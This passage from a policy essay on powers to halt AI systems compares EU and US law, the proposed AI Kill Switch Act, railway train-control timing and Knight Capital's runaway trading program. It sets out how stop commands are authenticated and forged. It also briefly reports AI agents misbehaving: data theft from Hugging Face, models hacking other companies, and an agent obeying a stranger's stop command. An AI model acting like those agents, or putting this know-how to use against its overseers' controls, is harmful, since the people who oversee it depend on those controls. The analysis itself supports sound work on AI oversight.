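The European Commission holds this power over general-purpose models such as Fable. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which suits a dispute about compliance better than an emergency in which an agent is causing damage.

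The table sets these powers side by side. Only the export controls and the two EU powers are law.

| Power and status | Trigger | Decision-maker | Standard of proof | Speed | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 (law, but their use on hosted models is legally doubtful) | A risk of military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security | Commerce Secretary | None published | Immediate | Negotiation with Commerce; limited court review | None |
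| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | One of four kinds of incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | No fixed deadline for the stop | Petition within 48 hours and answer within five days; appeals court | None |
| Anthropic's draft (not law) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | The government must prove the risk | Depends on the court | A judge decides before the stop | Presumably set by the court |
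| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Violation of the act | A court, at the attorney general's request | Ordinary civil standard | Developer able to shut down "promptly" | A judge decides before the stop | Set by the court |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 (law) | A risky AI system that breaks the Act's rules | National authority | An evaluation that finds a breach | At most 15 working days | National courts; the Commission if another country objects | None fixed |
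| EU AI Act, Article 93 (law) | A general-purpose model that breaks the rules or poses a systemic risk | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | No fixed deadline | EU courts | None fixed |

### Act first or ask a judge first

Rozenshtein objected that the June order had no standards and rested on disputed technical facts. He argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this by naming the official who decides, listing the incidents that justify an order and giving the company somewhere to appeal. But the official could still act on weak evidence, and an order could last indefinitely.

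Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals of this kind leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Applied to Lieu and Moran's bill, the objection is strongest on the last point. The bill is clear about who decides and fairly clear about the available actions, but its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe either a catastrophe or a chatbot going off topic.

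Another objection is that a compulsory kill switch would be a security hole. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that let officials decode messages. The comparison is only partly fair, since Lieu and Moran's bill would leave the switch with the company and give the government no direct access to it. Attackers could still try to seize the company's controls, but large providers already have ones that can cut off every customer, as Anthropic showed in June.

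The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treats the danger behind the bill as science fiction. Its example is an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and then attacks air traffic control. A government order would indeed achieve little in that case, because the company could not carry it out. The bill's sponsors answer that companies should have to build and maintain a working shutdown before anything like this happens. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can reliably stop it. By August, Rep. Ted Lieu was also arguing that advanced models were already hacking other companies, as his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) records.

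Officials may need the power to order a shutdown before asking a judge because an AI system can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare papers. But a mistaken order can also do a lot of damage, and the official who gave it may be slow to admit the mistake, which is a reason to require a judge's approval first. The better choice depends largely on how long it takes to get that approval and how long it takes to reverse a mistaken order.

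Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Suppose a real danger causes net harm *h* for every hour the system runs, and an unnecessary stop costs *c* for every hour it lasts. A judge takes *T* hours to approve an order. If the official acts alone, a mistaken order lasts *R* hours before someone reverses it. Assuming that the judge and the later reviewer both get the answer right, acting first is better when

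*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *R*

Suppose a judge could rule in 12 hours, while a petition under the AI Kill Switch Act takes the full seven days, or 168 hours. If the danger has an even chance of being real, acting first is worthwhile only when the danger does more than 14 times as much harm per hour as an unnecessary stop. The ratio would fall to 2 if review took one day, and rise to 36 if the stop lasted eighteen days, as Fable's did. So people who want officials to act quickly also have good reason to want quick review, because it makes a hasty order much easier to justify.

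Some dangers would pass even the hardest of these tests. If a model is helping to disable a power grid, *h* is enormous and 12 hours is far too long. But in the June case, the government probably had time to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Most of a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, and federal judges can grant such an order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. A judge might have deferred to the government on national security, but the government would at least have had to put its evidence in writing.

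Congress could let an official order a shutdown at once, with the order lapsing after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The period could be longer for one suspended account and much shorter for a model that millions of people use. US surveillance law has a similar rule for emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents. The attorney general can approve one at once, but the government must apply to a special court within seven days and end the wiretap if the court refuses.

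Such a law should also separate who decides from what they must prove. Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge and sets a very high threshold, while the AI Kill Switch Act gives it to an official and states no standard of proof. Congress could instead let an official stop a model immediately on credible written evidence of serious harm, including harm that hasn't happened yet, and require stronger proof before a judge extended the order. In June, that would have let Lutnick act on Friday evening, but the government would have had to defend its view of the jailbreak in court the following week.

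## Setting the time limit

A power to stop an AI system needs a limit on how long the system may take to stop. That limit should be based on the harm the system could do in that time. If people can agree on how much harm is tolerable and measure how quickly the system causes it, they can divide the tolerable harm by the rate to get the time limit. Railway engineers do a similar calculation, with metres of track in place of harm. If a legislature instead set a round number for every system, such as an hour, the limit would be far too long for a trading program and perhaps needlessly short for a system that ranks job applications.

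### What the railway clocks measure

US rules set two time limits on the equipment that brakes a train when its driver doesn't (Code of Federal Regulations, *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair*, 2023). The *delay time* of an automatic train stop or train control system may not exceed 8 seconds. The *acknowledging time* of an intermittent train stop, which works only at particular points such as signals, may not exceed 30 seconds.

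Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Time, delay* (1984), the 8 seconds start when the onboard equipment detects a more restrictive signal and end when the brakes start to apply. The limit therefore excludes any time the danger existed before the signal changed, and the time the train takes to slow from full speed after the brakes start to apply.

During the acknowledging time, the driver can prevent the automatic braking by hand. The time is presumably limited so that the driver can't suppress the brakes for a whole trip by holding down the acknowledging device.

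An 8-second delay is safe only if the train still has enough track ahead to stop, so the same rule requires railroads to allow for the delay when they space their signals. The regulations define stopping distance as the longest distance that any train on that stretch, running at its maximum authorised speed, needs to stop under full normal braking.

### Working out the distance

The train covers some distance at full speed during the delay and some more while it brakes:

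distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 60 mph, or 26.8 metres per second, covers about 215 m during an 8-second delay. If the brakes then slow it by 0.25 m/s every second, an assumed figure, it travels about 1,440 m more before stopping. The total is about 1,650 m, slightly over a mile. Braking lasts 107 seconds, so the delay is 7 per cent of the total time but 13 per cent of the distance.

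An engineer can also run the calculation backwards to find the longest delay that a given stretch of track allows:

delay = available distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Whether an 8-second delay is safe depends on how fast the train is going and how much room it has to stop. With 1,700 m available, a train at 60 mph can still stop in time after a delay of nearly 10 seconds, so equipment that takes 8 is fast enough. At 65 mph the delay must be less than half a second, so the railroad would have to give the warning earlier, improve the brakes or slow the train down.

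### Braking with uncertain weight and gradient

These calculations require knowing how well the train brakes. On a 1 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.1 m/s² of the deceleration, and the braking distance in the example grows from 1,440 m to about 2,370 m. Positive train control (PTC) can allow for the slope, but it has much less information about the train than about the track.

*Freight Train Positive Train Control Braking Enforcement Algorithm Research and Testing* (Pate, Anaya and Brosseau, 2019) gives an example. Some freight cars have a device that reduces the braking force when the car is empty, to keep the wheels from sliding. Cars with this device can have stronger brakes when loaded. A loaded car weighing 286,000 pounds might brake with 31,460 pounds of force if it has the device and 22,800 if it doesn't. When empty, the same car might brake with 15,730 pounds if it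 has the device and still 22,800 if it doesn't. The computer had data on how many cars were loaded and empty, but not on which had the device, so it had to use brake forces towards the low end for both loaded and empty cars.

The Transportation Technology Center's *Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm Definition Document* (2012) describes how one such program deals with the uncertainty. At regular intervals, the program predicts where the train would stop if the brakes were applied at that moment, using data such as the train's weight and length, the air pressure in its brake pipe and the gradient. About half of all trains would run past the predicted point, so the program adds a safety margin, the *target offset*, and brakes when the predicted stop plus the margin would exceed the train's limit.

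Engineers calculated the margin from hundreds of thousands of simulated stops, in which they varied the trains' characteristics. They aimed for the train to stop short of its limit 99.5 per cent of the time. The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) supported this design objective with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of the separate failures behind an accident. The automatic brake acts only after the crew has failed to brake, so overruns should be much rarer than one in 200 approaches. If, for example, crews failed on one approach in 100,000, and the train then overran in one of every 200 automatic stops, a train would pass its limit once in 20 million approaches.

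A large margin makes the railway slower, because trains brake earlier than they need to. In the Federal Railroad Administration's simulations, an early program stopped trains excessively short in 75 per cent of cases. Excessively short meant more than 1,200 feet before the target at 30 mph or above, or more than 500 feet at lower speeds. A redesigned program cut this to 8 per cent, but it stopped trains before the target in 98.9 per cent of cases, which just missed the safety objective. A commercial program met the objective, at 99.7 per cent, but stopped 40 per cent of trains excessively short.

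Passenger railways have the same trouble. Dasher, Anaya and Morrison (2023), in *I-ETMS™ Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement*, note that it is a particular concern for commuter lines with tight rush-hour timetables. When they tuned their test program to the trains of four passenger agencies, it met the 99.5 per cent objective, but more trains stopped too early.

An emergency-brake backup eases the conflict. The computer applies the normal brakes first, monitors how the train slows, and adds the emergency brake only if the train is going to overrun. Because the backup handles the trains that brake worst, the margin for all the others can be smaller.

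### From metres of track to harmful actions

A faulty AI system does harm while people are responding to it, and some harm may continue after it halts, such as orders that other companies have already begun to fill. So

total harm = rate of harm × stopping time + harm that continues afterwards

and therefore

longest stopping time = (tolerable harm − harm that continues afterwards) ÷ rate of harm

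Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each act once every 10 seconds, for a total of 100 actions a second. A fault makes every action bad, the company can tolerate 30,000 bad actions, and nothing continues after the halt. The agents must therefore stop within 300 seconds, or five minutes, of the fault. If detecting the fault takes two minutes and deciding to stop takes another two, one minute remains to send the command, check it and halt the agents.

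The company could base the 30,000 on how many actions its staff can reverse. Fifteen people who each reverse 50 actions an hour could get through that many in a 40-hour week. This approach suits duplicate orders but not actions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing medical records, where the tolerable number may be close to zero. The people who would suffer the harm should also have some say in the figure, because the company will be tempted to set it too high.

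The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Longest stopping time |
|---|---|
| None | 300 seconds |
| 6,000 bad actions still take effect after the halt | 240 seconds |
| Only one action in ten is bad | 3,000 seconds |
| Each agent acts every 30 seconds instead of every 10 | 900 seconds |
| The number of faulty agents doubles every minute | About 130 seconds |

In the second row, detecting and deciding use up all the available time. If the harm that continues afterwards exceeds the tolerable harm, the formula gives a negative time, and no stop command can be fast enough. The company would have to delay each action before it takes effect, or prevent the system from taking such actions at all. Slowing the agents down, as in the fourth row, is like lowering a train's speed limit.

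Average times are a poor basis for the calculation, for the same reason that PTC can't rely on its central estimate. Suppose each of the five steps finishes within its allotted time 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five will then be on time only 95 per cent of the time. To reach the railways' 99.5 per cent, each step has to be on time 99.9 per cent of the time. That is slightly too strict, since a quick step can make up for a slow one, but it shows roughly how reliable a person must be if a company depends on them to decide within two minutes, including at three in the morning on a public holiday. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their contact procedures for out-of-hours emergencies, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time.

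### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nobody stopped a faulty program soon enough. The program was much simpler than a modern AI agent, but *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in unusual detail.

In late July, Knight installed new code for routing customers' orders, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the new orders carried a marker that activated it. The program had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program, which could no longer detect when an order was filled and so would not stop.

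On 1 August the faulty program turned 212 customer orders into millions. Over about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades and acquired about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, a mix of bets on rising and falling prices. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, or $170,000 a second. These averages are rough because the pace varied and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions.

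The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and the firm had kept operating. If Knight could tolerate a loss of about that size, it had at most 44 seconds to stop on 1 August, but it took about 60 times that long.

Knight's computers detected the fault before it did any harm. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, they sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If someone had acted on the first one, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server.

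When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the faulty trades would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and under heavy trading it fell behind.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too. They would have done much better to disconnect the router before looking for the cause.

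An automatic stop would have been fairly easy to design, since a program that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have found millions going out and only 212 coming in. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, which took effect when losses exceeded a limit, but it had none for the router. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the commission's first under its market access rule.

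The EU's rules on algorithmic trading now require a firm's monitoring to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $850,000 in losses every five seconds. An alert at five seconds would have left 39 of the 44 seconds to respond. After the alert, the rules require only that the firm have a process for acting "as soon as possible". One person with a button and permission to use it might act within 39 seconds, but probably not if they had to understand the fault first.

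### When the system should stop itself

In the AI cases with known timings, detection and human decisions also took most of the time. Detection took 97 per cent of the time between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and OpenAI's first move to stop its agents. In June 2026, US officials took longer to decide on the order against Anthropic's models than the company took to carry it out. These are only two cases, and the halt itself can also be slow. OpenAI took ten days to complete its own. But in both cases, a faster off-switch alone would have saved less time than earlier detection or a quicker decision.

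An automatic trigger stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold, and a person then reviews whether it should have stopped. The stopping time therefore doesn't include the time a person takes to decide. The case for an automatic trigger is strongest when the system must stop faster than people can reliably stop it. Knight had 44 seconds, so it needed an automatic stop. If a system ranks job applications for a decision next month, there is probably time for a person to decide whether to stop it.

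The choice between an automatic trigger and a member of staff also depends on cost, like the choice in the last section between acting first and asking a judge first. Suppose a real fault costs $10,000 a minute and a person takes four minutes longer than an automatic trigger to stop it. The trigger saves $40,000 on each real alarm. If an unnecessary pause costs $500 a minute and lasts ten minutes until someone reviews it, each false alarm costs $5,000. The trigger therefore saves more than it costs if more than one alarm in nine is real.

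That sum leaves out the effect of frequent false stops on staff. People who see eight pointless pauses for every useful one may start to release the system without checking, or raise the threshold until it catches nothing. The two-stage braking in PTC suggests a partial remedy. The first threshold could slow the agents or hold their new orders, and a second could revoke their credentials if the bad actions continued.

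An automatic trigger also needs something to measure. Duplicate orders, money spent and records deleted are easy to count, but misleading medical answers and defamatory statements are much harder because someone has to judge each one. Another AI model could judge them, but it would make mistakes of its own, so it may be better for it to alert a person than to stop the whole service. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens when the system stops. Freezing the ambulance service's system would do far more harm than switching it to manual dispatch.

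OpenAI's new rule requires a pause unless staff can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes, which puts it between the two kinds of trigger. Like a train driver's acknowledging time, it gives a person a limited time to prevent the stop. It also has the same weakness, since a person can dismiss a genuine alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Thirty minutes is a long time for some systems. The 1,000 agents in the example would take 180,000 actions in that time, six times the tolerable number.

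After an automatic stop, the review should come before the system runs again. For trains whose automatic brakes have a reset device, US rules give railroads two ways to arrange this. Either the device can't release the brakes until the train has stopped, or the driver can't reach it from his usual position. Either way, he can't cancel the braking with a quick movement of the hand while he keeps driving. A "resume" button directly beneath an alert lets an operator restart an AI system without pausing to think.

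### Seconds for trains, days for AI

Most of the deadlines in current and proposed AI law are for reporting an incident or correcting a breach. Railroads have reporting deadlines too. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Signal & Train Control Compliance Manual*, a railroad has 24 hours to report by telephone an accident caused by a signal failure, and 15 days to report in writing any failure that gives a train a clearer signal than it should have, whether or not an accident follows.

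| Rule | Time limit | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading | 5 seconds | From the event to the alert |
| US automatic train control | 8 seconds | From detection on board to the start of braking |
| California driverless cars | 2 minutes | From an official's message to the instruction to the fleet |
| US railway signal failures | 24 hours for an accident, 15 days for a dangerous failure | Reporting to the government |
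| California's SB 53 | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | Reporting to the government |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Reporting to the government; no fixed limit for the stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | At most 15 working days | From an authority's order to the company's correction, withdrawal or recall |

SB 53 happens to use the same 24-hour and 15-day deadlines as the railway rules, but railways also have the 8-second limit. Among the AI laws in the table, only the rules for driverless cars have an equivalent to that limit. The 1,000 faulty agents would take 8.6 million actions in 24 hours and about 130 million in 15 days. Reporting deadlines are meant to let the government investigate and warn others, not to stop the agents, so a company could meet every deadline in SB 53 and still leave its agents running the whole time.

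A single stopping time for every AI system would be a mistake, and railroads don't have one for every train. The 8-second limit can apply nationwide because it covers only what the equipment does after it detects the signal. Each railroad works out its signal spacing from its own speeds, brakes and gradients.

An AI law could divide the problem in the same way. It could set one limit on the time between the arrival of a valid stop command and the halt, perhaps a minute for models and agents running on a company's own servers. Each deployer would then have to calculate how much time it has to detect a problem and decide to stop, and show that its staff can meet that time. A deployer that couldn't would have to slow its agents down or install an automatic stop. Since the time available depends so heavily on the tolerable harm, a regulator should approve the harm figure, much as railroads need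 federal approval to change their braking calculations.

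## Checking that a stop command is real

If an AI system must halt within a minute of receiving a valid stop command, it has less than a minute to check that the command is valid. A weak check lets strangers stop the system, as happened with the agent that shut itself down for a stranger after checking only his display name. But a strict check may delay a genuine command until the harm is done, or refuse it because the sender has lost a password.

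Railways have had trouble with strict checks too. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) describes a prototype of positive train control (PTC) that made drivers type an eight-digit code to confirm each order. While typing it, some drivers ran past the point they had permission to reach. The FRA rejected the easiest alternative, a single button, because pressing it wouldn't show that the driver had understood the order. Under the older practice, the crew reads the order back to the dispatcher over the radio, which takes longer but exposes misunderstandings.

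### What US railways must prove

Section 236.1033 of the federal railway rules, in the eCFR, the government's online edition, covers every wireless message between the office, trackside and onboard parts of a PTC system. Each message must carry cryptographic proof of *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered it, and of *authentication*, meaning that it came from the sender it names. The proof depends on *keys*, secret numbers that the sender and receiver use in the calculation. The rule makes three main demands:

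- The algorithm must have the approval of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a similar body that the FRA accepts.
- The railroad must protect the readable form of each key against disclosure, alteration and substitution, and keep it behind a tamper-resistant mechanism.
- The railroad must revoke a key if someone discloses it without permission, or when the algorithm reaches the end of the lifespan set by its standards body.

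The Federal Railroad Administration explained these demands when it issued the rule in 2010. It wanted approved algorithms because they are public and experts have tried hard to break them. Ordinary error-detecting codes were not enough because they catch messages garbled by interference but can't stop someone who alters a message on purpose. For tamper resistance, an attempt to get at the keys should either fail or very probably leave evidence, but this doesn't require steel or concrete. The FRA called key distribution the most important part of secure transmission and recommended changing keys often so that a stolen key exposes less.

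A train must be able to verify that an order is genuine, but keeping the order secret is optional, because it usually doesn't matter who else can read it. The railroads contested several other parts of the 2010 rule, but nobody commented on this part.

### How a signed command works

Suppose the furniture maker from the first section gives its hinge supplier a secret key, *K*, when they open the account. On Saturday morning the clerk finds 840 orders and clicks "stop". The supplier's software writes a message, *m*, which names the account, asks the agent to place no more orders with the supplier, and includes a message number and the time. It then calculates

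tag = MAC(*K*, *m*)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that turns a key and a message into a short string. Without *K*, nobody can feasibly work out the right tag, and changing one character of the message produces a completely different one. The ordinary program that controls the agent's access to its tools then does the following:

1. It calculates the tag from the message and its own copy of *K*, and rejects the message if the two tags differ.
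2. It checks that the time is recent and that the message number is higher than the last one it accepted from this supplier. Otherwise someone who had recorded a genuine stop command could send it again a month later, which is a *replay*.
3. It looks up what this supplier may order. The supplier's key might stop orders to the supplier and nothing else.
4. It stops those orders, records the message and returns a confirmation with a tag of its own, so that the clerk knows the stop has worked.

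A computer can complete the first three steps in a few milliseconds, so a check can be strict without being slow. The effort is in issuing, storing and replacing the keys beforehand. If a supplier loses its key, its stop commands will fail the check until it gets a new one.

A shared key is also weak evidence in a dispute, because the furniture maker holds *K* too and could make up a stop command and claim that the supplier sent it. A *digital signature* avoids this with a pair of keys. The sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The FRA says that signatures provide "nearly irrefutable evidence" of where a message came from. Signatures are therefore better for government orders, because the company could later show a court exactly what it received, and a thief who broke into the company would find nothing there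 that could be used to forge an order. Neither method shows whether the holder of a key has a good reason for the stop.

### Keys that change every 30 seconds

PTC's trackside units broadcast to every train in range, over radio links with little spare capacity. *Identity Management for Interoperable PTC Systems in Bandwidth-Limited Environments* (Goel, Wijesekera and Bondi, 2014), a study for the FRA, concluded that the planned protection for these broadcasts was too weak. It proposed using a different key in every time slot.

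Their scheme relies on a *hash function*, H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to run backwards. Starting from a secret value *X*, a computer applies it again and again:

*h*₁ = H(*X*), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂), and so on

The trackside unit then uses the results in reverse order. With 30-second slots, one day needs 2,880 keys. The first slot uses *h*₂₈₈₀, the second uses *h*₂₈₇₉, and the last uses *h*₁. Someone who learns the key for the first slot can't calculate the key for the second, because that would mean running H backwards. A message recorded in one slot also fails in later ones, because the key has changed.

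A train receives the starting values with its permission to enter the area. It calculates the same sequence and picks the key for the current slot. Clocks on trains and beside the track never agree perfectly, so for a short time around each change the train accepts both the current key and the next one. Goel and colleagues also built a fallback in case the sequence runs out before the back office has set up a new one. Their program checks each message for accidental damage, then for tampering. It also checks whether the contents make sense, for example whether the trackside unit named in the message exists, and logs the results for investigators.

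The scheme was a prototype tested over ordinary network connections instead of radio, so the tests showed little about how it would perform on a working railway. It also depends on keeping the starting values secret even though every train in the area needs them. Longer slots tolerate less accurate clocks but leave a recorded message usable for longer. An AI company could use a similar sequence to broadcast one stop command to thousands of agents. But connections within a data centre can easily carry full digital signatures, which avoid giving every agent a secret that could be used to forge commands.

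### Two railway stops without proof of the sender

Canada's rule on waved objects requires no proof of identity either. But the sender of a remote command can stay out of sight and stop many trains, while someone waving a coat has to stand where the driver can see them and usually stops only one.

Poland's *radio-stop* lets railway staff halt trains remotely in an emergency. In August 2023, trains still obeyed it without verification of who had sent the command. Late on 25 August, unauthorised commands stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, and traffic resumed at about 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false stops followed on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland* (2023) puts the weekend's total at nearly 100 trains stopped or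 delayed. On 29 August, another 25 trains stopped in four regions. According to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*, the railway's operator said passengers had been in no danger and the average delay was seven minutes.

Police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. In a separate case, a 57-year-old man had been stopping trains on Wrocław's bridges for more than a year when officers caught him in the act, according to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency (ABW).

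Years earlier, Poland's state audit office had called the radio-stop system badly secured, as Radio Kraków's *Raport Najwyższej Izby Kontroli w sprawie bezpieczeństwa na kolei* reported. The auditors counted 1,873 unauthorised uses between 2012 and mid-2017, and found that the operator mostly recorded them and tried, with little success, to find the senders. Over the same period, the system prevented 58 accidents. That is about 32 false stops for each accident prevented, which may well be worthwhile if a typical false stop delays a few trains by seven minutes. That probably helps explain why the railway kept the system running while it waited for a better one.

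Three years after the false stops of August 2023, the replacement was still unfinished. It is part of a new digital radio network called GSM-R, which the operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, says greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. In a letter to an industry group in August 2024, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (2024) attributed the delays to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a contractor that it accused of making too little effort and doing substandard work. The two sides were then in mediation. By July 2026 the operator had nine bids for a contract worth 735 million złoty to extend the network and finish work already begun, according to Telecompaper's *Polish railway carrier PKP PLK gets 9 bids for contract*. In October it completed radio tests on the main line south from Warsaw and could move on to testing the train control system that uses the radio, according to netTG.pl's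 *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK*.

The American case concerns a device on the last car of a freight train that can apply the brakes when the locomotive commands it by radio. In July 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on a flaw in this radio link, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. The link had no adequate check that a command came from the train's own locomotive, and the flaw was present in equipment across the North American freight network. CISA warned that an attacker might use it to stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, but knew of no case in which anyone had done so.

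Neil Smith, one of the researchers credited in the advisory, says he first reported the problem in 2012 and the industry dismissed it as theoretical. It is hard to fix because any locomotive may have to work with any rear device, and the railroads own tens of thousands of both. When CISA published its advisory, the Association of American Railroads was planning new equipment and a new protocol, with installation expected to start in 2026 at the earliest and take years, so much of the old equipment is probably still in use in late 2026.

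The 2010 rule did not prevent this because it covers only PTC's own messages. A freight train can therefore have a PTC computer at one end that rejects every unauthenticated message and a brake at the other end that accepts them. AI companies could easily make the same mistake. A provider might require a digital signature for every stop command sent to its servers, while its customer-support staff suspend accounts at the request of any caller who sounds convincing.

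### What a light or strict check costs

Whether a check should be light or strict depends on how often people forge commands and how much a missed stop would cost. Take some invented figures. A company receives ten forged stop commands a year, and each one that succeeds causes a false stop costing $2 million. It has one real emergency every ten years, and missing it would cost $500 million. The average yearly cost is then

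10 × (share of forgeries accepted) × $2m + 0.1 × (share of genuine commands lost) × $500m

A light check accepts 20 per cent of forged commands and loses 0.1 per cent of genuine ones. A strict check accepts only 0.1 per cent of forgeries, but it takes so long that the stop comes too late in 5 per cent of emergencies. The company could also use both checks, pausing the system as soon as a command passes the light check and keeping it paused until the strict check is done. Each pause costs $100,000.

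| Method | Yearly cost of forgeries | Yearly cost of missed emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check only | $4.00m | $0.05m | $4.05m |
| Strict check only | $0.02m | $2.50m | $2.52m |
| Pause after the light check, then strict check | $0.22m | $0.05m | about $0.27m |

Combining the light and strict checks costs about a ninth as much as using the strict check alone. Two forgeries a year still pass the light check, but each causes a $0.1 million pause instead of a $2 million stop. In a real emergency, the strict check can be slow because the system has already paused.

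The ranking of the two simple methods depends heavily on the number of forgeries. With fewer than about six a year, the light check would be cheaper than the strict one. The combination is less sensitive to that number, and it is cheaper than the strict check as long as a pause costs less than about $1.2 million. The cost of a pause depends on the safe state the company has chosen.

Easy pauses may also attract more forgeries. At about 120 forgeries a year, the combination would cost as much as the strict check alone. Poland's railway recorded about 340 unauthorised stops a year in the period its auditors examined, though the resulting delays would have cost far less than the figures invented here. A company facing that many forgeries would need a better light check or a limit on how often unproved commands can pause the system.

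These figures hold only if the strict check, though slow, never rejects a genuine command. If it wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them and the system then resumed, the yearly cost would rise by $0.5 million, to about $0.77 million. When a check is inconclusive, the system should therefore stay paused until a person has investigated the reported danger.

### Orders by letter and telephone

A government order to an AI company may arrive without cryptographic proof that it is genuine. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order reached Anthropic as a letter. Officials had already been talking to the company for hours, so it had little reason to suspect a forgery. A smaller company that had never dealt with the department would have had much less evidence that such a letter, arriving at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, was real.

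Forged official demands have fooled large companies. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers posing as police officers the previous year. The hackers sent emergency requests, which companies may answer without a court order. If officials can order a shutdown without a judge, hackers could forge that order in the same way. A familiar voice isn't good evidence either. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to several foreign ministers.

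Most of the remedy is cheap, but the company and the agency have to arrange it before an emergency:

- **Named contacts.** Each side gives the other a short list of people who may send or receive an order, with numbers that somebody answers at night. Both sides update the list when people change jobs, for the same reason that a railroad revokes a compromised key.
- **Call-back.** Whoever receives an order ends the call and rings the agency on a number from the list, never one from the letter or the caller. An impostor can copy an official's voice but would also have to take over the official's telephone line.
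- **Reading back.** The company repeats which models and users the order covers and when it takes effect. In June this might have established at once whether officials understood that barring foreign nationals would mean cutting off everyone.
- **Two-person approval.** A second employee has to agree before the company carries out the broadest and most disruptive orders.

Requiring two people to approve a stop command makes it harder to fake but more likely to be delayed. Suppose an impostor could fool any one employee 20 per cent of the time. Requiring two would cut this to 4 per cent if they judged independently, but the improvement would be smaller in practice because they will often hear the same story from the same caller. If each employee is out of reach 5 per cent of the time, needing both raises the chance of a delay from 5 per cent to nearly 10. It makes sense to let one person on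 call order a pause and to require two for a full shutdown.

An agency could also sign its orders digitally. US federal employees already carry identity cards that can produce digital signatures, so this wouldn't require new technology. The company would still need to know which officials had the authority to order a shutdown, because a valid signature proves only who signed the order.

The law should allow time for these checks. A company facing fines of up to $20 million a day, as under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, may obey a doubtful letter because checking it looks risky. Congress could protect a company that pauses the affected service immediately and completes its checks within, say, 30 minutes. The agency could also list the number and time of each order on its website, without the reasons. When train dispatchers read orders over an open radio channel, other crews sometimes notice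 a mistake, such as permission to enter a track that another train occupies. The FRA worried that electronic delivery would remove this safeguard. A public list would give AI orders some of the same protection and make forgeries easier to spot.

Most outsiders will never be on a list of contacts, so it may be quicker to check what they report than who they are. If the hinge supplier's clerk telephones without a key, a manager can search the purchasing agent's log and find 840 identical orders, and then it hardly matters who is calling. If a business the agent is dealing with asks to be left alone, the company only needs to know that the request comes from that business. A reply from the address the agent has been sending orders to would be good enough evidence for such a narrow stop.

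### Identity and revocation for AI agents

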